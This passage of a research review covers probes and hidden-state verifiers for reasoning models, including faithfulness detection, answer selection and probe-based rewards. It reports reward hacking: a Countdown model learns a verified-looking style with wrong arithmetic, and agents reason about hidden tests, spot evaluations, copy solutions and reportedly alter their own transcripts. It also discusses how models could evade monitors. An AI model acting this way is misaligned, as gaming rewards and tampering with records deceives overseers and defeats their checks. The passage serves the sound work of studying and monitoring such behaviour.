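The detector's lead over ordinary probes depends on the measure. With Qwen3 on BonaFide, its balanced accuracy was 0.852, compared with 0.758 for a probe on the middle token of the trace. But the probe had the higher AUROC, 0.898 compared with 0.883. AUROC measures how well the traces are ranked, whatever the cut-off, so part of the probe's lower balanced accuracy may come from where the cut-off was set.

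The detector also did far better than language models that judged the text, but those judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. On BonaFide, the label depends largely on what the text says. In every trace, the model follows a misleading hint to a wrong answer, and the trace counts as faithful if the model acknowledges in it that it relied on the hint. A stronger judge that was given the hint could check this by reading the trace. The detector may be responding to the same acknowledgements, since the tokens that best separated faithful from unfaithful traces included "text", "provided" and "statement".

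A more basic problem is that most of the traces came from other models. Ten models wrote BonaFide's traces and four wrote FaithCoT-Bench's, and Wang, He and colleagues ran all of them through Qwen3 and Llama to obtain hidden states. Those hidden states reflect how one model processes another's text, so they cannot contain anything the original model computed but left out of the trace. In most cases, then, the detector relies on what a second model can infer from the written text.

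The lens could still be useful in that role. When trained on one part of FaithCoT-Bench and tested on another, it kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy. With Qwen3, balanced accuracy fell from about 0.72 to 0.64, which removes more than a third of the lens's advantage over guessing. To find out whether the lens reveals undisclosed reasoning, researchers would need to read each model's hidden states while it writes its own trace, and compare the result with that of a strong judge that sees the same text.

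## Can internal signals be used to choose and reward answers?

Choosing among several answers to one problem is a harder test for a probe than predicting correctness over many problems, because knowing how hard the problem is does not help. (It does help with early stopping and with deciding how many answers to sample.)

Training a model on a probe's score is harder still, because training changes the model and may change how its hidden states relate to correctness. The model may also learn to produce whatever raises the score, whether or not its answers improve.

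### Three small verifiers and their labels

A verifier scores candidate answers so that a program can pick the best one. For mathematics, many of the strongest verifiers are process reward models, which are language models with billions of parameters that read a solution and score each step. Verifiers that read hidden states can be much smaller, because the model that produces those states has already done most of the computation.

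*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with fewer than 10 million parameters to estimate the probability that each step in a reasoning trace is correct. One version takes hidden states from every layer as input, and another takes attention weights and the model's scores for the most likely next tokens. A trace's score is its lowest step score, so a trace with step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 gets 0.3 and ranks below one with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6.

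To train the network, they generated three traces for each of 10,800 maths problems and had a language model mark every step. The marker was either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that had written the trace. Both markers received the reference answer, so even the second option, which they call self-supervised, needs problems with known answers.

HSRM, the method in Li and Zhu (2026), *HSRM*, needs only final answers marked right or wrong. It passes the last-layer hidden states at the ends of the steps through a network of about 2 million parameters, which gives one score, s, for the whole trace. Li and Zhu sampled 64 answers to each training problem and compared every right answer with every wrong one to the same problem:

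loss = average of log(1 + exp(−(s(right) − s(wrong))))

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the right answer scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Problems whose answers are all right or all wrong add nothing to the loss, so the network cannot reduce its loss just by recognising hard problems.

The simplest of the three methods is CLUE, from Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. As they describe in an earlier version, *CLUE* (2025), they subtract the hidden states at the start of a trace from those at its end, which gives one vector of change per layer, Δ₍ℓ₎. They average these vectors over 10,000 correct traces to get V₍ℓ₎, and rank new traces by their distance from that average:

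distance = (1/L) · Σ ‖Δ₍ℓ₎ − V₍ℓ₎‖

CLUE ranks an answer higher when its trace is closer to the average of the correct traces. It also averages 10,000 incorrect traces, for use when the task is to label a single answer right or wrong. CLUE has no weights to train, but it needs 20,000 marked traces.

### How much better the chosen answers are

Majority voting is the natural baseline for all three methods.

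| Method | Answers per problem | Compared with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| ReProbe | 5 or 10 | Better on two of three datasets |
| HSRM | 8 | No comparison |
| CLUE, top answer alone | 64 | Better in 4 of 9 tests, level in 2, worse in 3 |
| CLUE, vote among the top 16 | 64 | Better in 7 of 9 tests, level in 2 |

Ni and colleagues tested ReProbe with Qwen3-8B on eight datasets covering maths, planning and general knowledge. A single attempt was right 59.8% of the time on average. Using ReProbe to choose among several attempts raised this to between 61.9% and 62.8%, depending on the version, compared with 61.5% for the best process reward models, which were up to 810 times larger. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 72.1%, so the best version of ReProbe achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. That version used attention weights and token scores, not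 hidden states.

The paper reports majority voting results for only three datasets. The hidden-state versions scored 1.5 to 4.4 points higher than voting on two sets of general-knowledge questions, but 1.5 points lower on GSM8K.

These results come from a model with its reasoning mode off. Ni and colleagues tested answer selection with reasoning on in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. ReProbe raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. A score based on token probabilities did equally well, and the best process reward model reached 63.0%.

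Ni and colleagues also used ReProbe to guide traces as the model wrote them, through a method called beam search. A program keeps five partial traces, samples five continuations of each, and keeps the five highest-scoring of the 25. The best version of ReProbe averaged 76.6% on seven datasets, against 71.6% for the better of two process reward models. But on MATH, all four versions of ReProbe scored below the 92.4% achieved with a single ordinary attempt, so choosing the highest-scoring next step does not always lead to a better answer.

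HSRM matched or beat a text verifier with about 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of Qwen3 model and maths benchmark. Li and Zhu also compared it with simple scores such as token probability, entropy and length. They picked the best of these for each combination after seeing the results, which favours the simple scores. HSRM was still ahead in 12 combinations, level in two and behind in two, but its average lead was only about 0.6 points. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model did better than HSRM on the harder benchmarks.

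With the full training set and reasoning mode off, HSRM's within-problem AUROC was about 0.64 to 0.72 on GSM8K but only about 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH-500. It was higher when reasoning mode was on and HSRM read only the answer written after the reasoning, reaching 0.74 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.88 for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. When HSRM also read the reasoning, it was 0.67 for both models. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the reasoning may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects. The 0.88 may be unreliable because, judging by the reported accuracies, the test had only about 100 problems, and Qwen3-4B probably gave a mix of right and wrong answers on few of them.

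For CLUE, each cell below gives three accuracies in this order: a majority vote over all 64 answers, CLUE's top answer, and a vote among CLUE's top 16 answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 / 66.7 / 70.0 | 36.7 / 40.0 / 43.3 | 44.4 / 46.5 / 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | 80.0 / 83.3 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 76.7 / 83.3 | 56.6 / 52.5 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 90.0 / 90.0 / 93.3 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 | 61.1 / 56.6 / 62.6 |

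The gain quoted in the abstract, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is the largest. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so this gain amounts to four more correct answers, and most of the other AIME gains amount to one. The pattern across nine tests is more persuasive than any single result. A voting method based on token confidence did about as well as CLUE with DeepSeek-8B, but with the two smaller models it was usually worse than an ordinary majority vote.

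### Why some probes choose badly

These gains seem to conflict with the results from Yuan and colleagues' probe, which chose answers less accurately than a majority vote. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Their probe was trained on traces for only 100 problems, and nothing in its training required it to distinguish between attempts at the same problem. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) finds that scores computed across questions consistently overstate how well a signal ranks attempts at the same question.

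In Li and Zhu's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the results depended on both the training loss and the number of training problems. Replacing their paired loss with one that scored each answer separately lowered within-problem AUROC on GSM8K from 0.72 to 0.69 and the accuracy of the chosen answers from 85.9% to 83.9%. Reducing the number of training problems from 500 to 25 lowered AUROC more, from 0.72 to 0.61.

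A weak score can help by removing some bad answers before a vote, even if its first choice is unreliable. CLUE's single top answer was often no better than a majority vote, and for Polaris-4B on GPQA it was right 52.5% of the time, less often than an answer picked at random (55.2%). Yet on the same questions, a vote among CLUE's top 16 answers beat a vote among all the answers by 3 points. The CLUE results are therefore compatible with the failure of Yuan and colleagues, who used their probe to pick a single answer.

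How a model was trained may matter too. In the 2025 version of their work, Liang and colleagues found that CLUE helped two models trained by reinforcement learning but did little for two trained to imitate worked solutions. They suggest that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly because it penalises wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones. The comparison covers only four models, which also differ in other ways, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

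### A near-perfect probe as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a reward function scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. An exact checker can supply the reward when one is available. A probe would be more useful where there is no checker, but then nothing directly prevents the model from learning to raise the probe's score without giving better answers.

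Abraham Yeung and Anagha Ramaswamy tested this in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a project for a Stanford reinforcement-learning course. They used a version of the Countdown number game with three or four numbers, where a program can check every answer. They started with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned from worked examples, and trained it for 100 steps using that program's checks as the reward. Its accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

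A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of this model's reasoning had a pooled AUROC of 0.98 on new problems and an average within-problem AUROC of 0.93. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe had an AUROC of 0.97 and raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

They then trained the smaller model with the probe's score as the only reward, starting one run from the checker-trained version and another from the original. The average probe score rose to 0.99 in both runs, but accuracy on new problems, judged by the first answer in each attempt, fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

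In the second run, the model learned the style of a good solution without the arithmetic. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of that style, including "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the answer. At least three of them appeared in 100% of this model's attempts, compared with 15% of the checker-trained model's. In one attempt, it had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. The correlation between the style and correctness fell from a moderate 0.32 before this training to almost zero afterwards.

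Two other designs avoided the collapse by keeping the checker. One multiplied the two scores:

reward = checker score × probe score

The checker gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format, and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the probe prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one:

| Attempt | Checker | Probe | Reward from probe alone | Reward from product |
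|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plainly written | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, polished | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The other design used the probe to choose the best four of every eight attempts for training, and the checker to reward those four. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher with the product and 1.5 points higher with the selection than with the checker alone. Neither gain was statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted one attempt per problem. They also propose using the probe only to reduce random variation in training, which should leave the training goal unchanged, but they have not tested this.

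They conclude that a probe is safer the less directly it influences training. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that training succeeded when the exact checker remained in the reward. Their successful designs therefore offer little help on tasks without a checker, where a probe would be most useful.

The study is a course report covering one game and one training algorithm. It has a single probe-only run from each starting point, and all the reward experiments used the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It shows that a probe can be excellent at choosing answers and still fail as a reward, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with larger models or other tasks.

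### A probe reward that worked

Researchers at Goodfire report a counterexample with a larger model and a different task. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to correct false claims in its own long answers:

1. Two probes find factual claims in the text and estimate which are false.
2. The model reviews each suspect claim and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
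3. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction succeeded.
4. The reward is that estimate multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the probes' training labels by searching the web to check claims. Using Gemini directly for 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

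The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The 58% figure also relies on sampling 32 possible corrections and using the reward probes to choose one. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so it had not improved by saying less, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks. Gemini also judged the final results, so any systematic errors in its fact-checking could affect both the training labels and the evaluation.

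Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of collapse partly to where the reward probes read hidden states. They ran the text through a fixed copy of the original model, so the model in training could not raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. Yeung and Ramaswamy instead read hidden states from the latest version of the trained model, which they reloaded each round. But using a fixed copy cannot fully explain the lack of collapse, because the Countdown model raised its score through its wording, and probes reading a fixed copy can also score wording wrongly. The readability and topic ratings may have helped, or learning to correct facts may have been easier than fooling the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could change this.

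Some methods compute a reward by comparing the hidden states of several attempts. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards similarity only among attempts known to be correct, so it still depends on a checker. *Silence the Judge* (2026) instead bases its reward on how the attempts' hidden states cluster, and tests this on Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters.

Without the checker, training can reinforce a model's mistakes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for giving its most common answer eventually makes it always give that answer, right or wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time, this training would eliminate the right answer. Rewards based on clusters could have a similar effect if most attempts contain the same mistake and their hidden states cluster together.

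### Detecting cheating instead of errors

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a faulty test. A monitor for reward hacking has to detect how the model got its answer, not whether the answer is correct. A programming agent that copies a known solution from memory may pass every test, in which case a good correctness probe would score its answer highly. An agent that makes an honest attempt and fails should get a low correctness score but not trigger the monitor.

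Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests, recognising an evaluation and copying solutions from memory. A definition that counted only completed cheating would probably give lower rates.

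The monitor's labels do not require an answer key. Goodfire found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference between average hidden states on simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction represents, it looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in use, and another described an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These examples suggest that the direction represents something broader than a quirk of the synthetic code.

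Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that language models miss when reading the agents' reasoning. Reading the text can fail if an agent hides what it is doing. According to Goodfire, some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts. To show that a probe caught cheating that a reader missed, researchers need separate evidence of it, such as the files the agent opened or a close match between its code and a published solution.

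A strong argument for probes is that they cost less than having a second language model read every transcript. Goodfire considers that approach too slow and expensive at scale, and notes that one Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts.

As with detectors of arithmetic errors, false alarms matter most when the target is rare. If a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, about 99% of its flags are correct when half of all attempts involve cheating. When only one in 1,000 attempts involves cheating, about 8% of its flags are correct.

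Rare misconduct also leaves few examples for training a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonest answers. With only one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. Having a language model write extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. Probes trained on synthetic examples of cheating therefore need testing on real cases.

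Goodfire proposes using the monitor to pause suspicious runs and to find faulty tests or impossible tasks that encourage cheating. In these uses, the probe's score is not part of the reward. If developers instead penalised a model whenever the probe flagged cheating, the model might learn to cheat in ways the probe does not detect.
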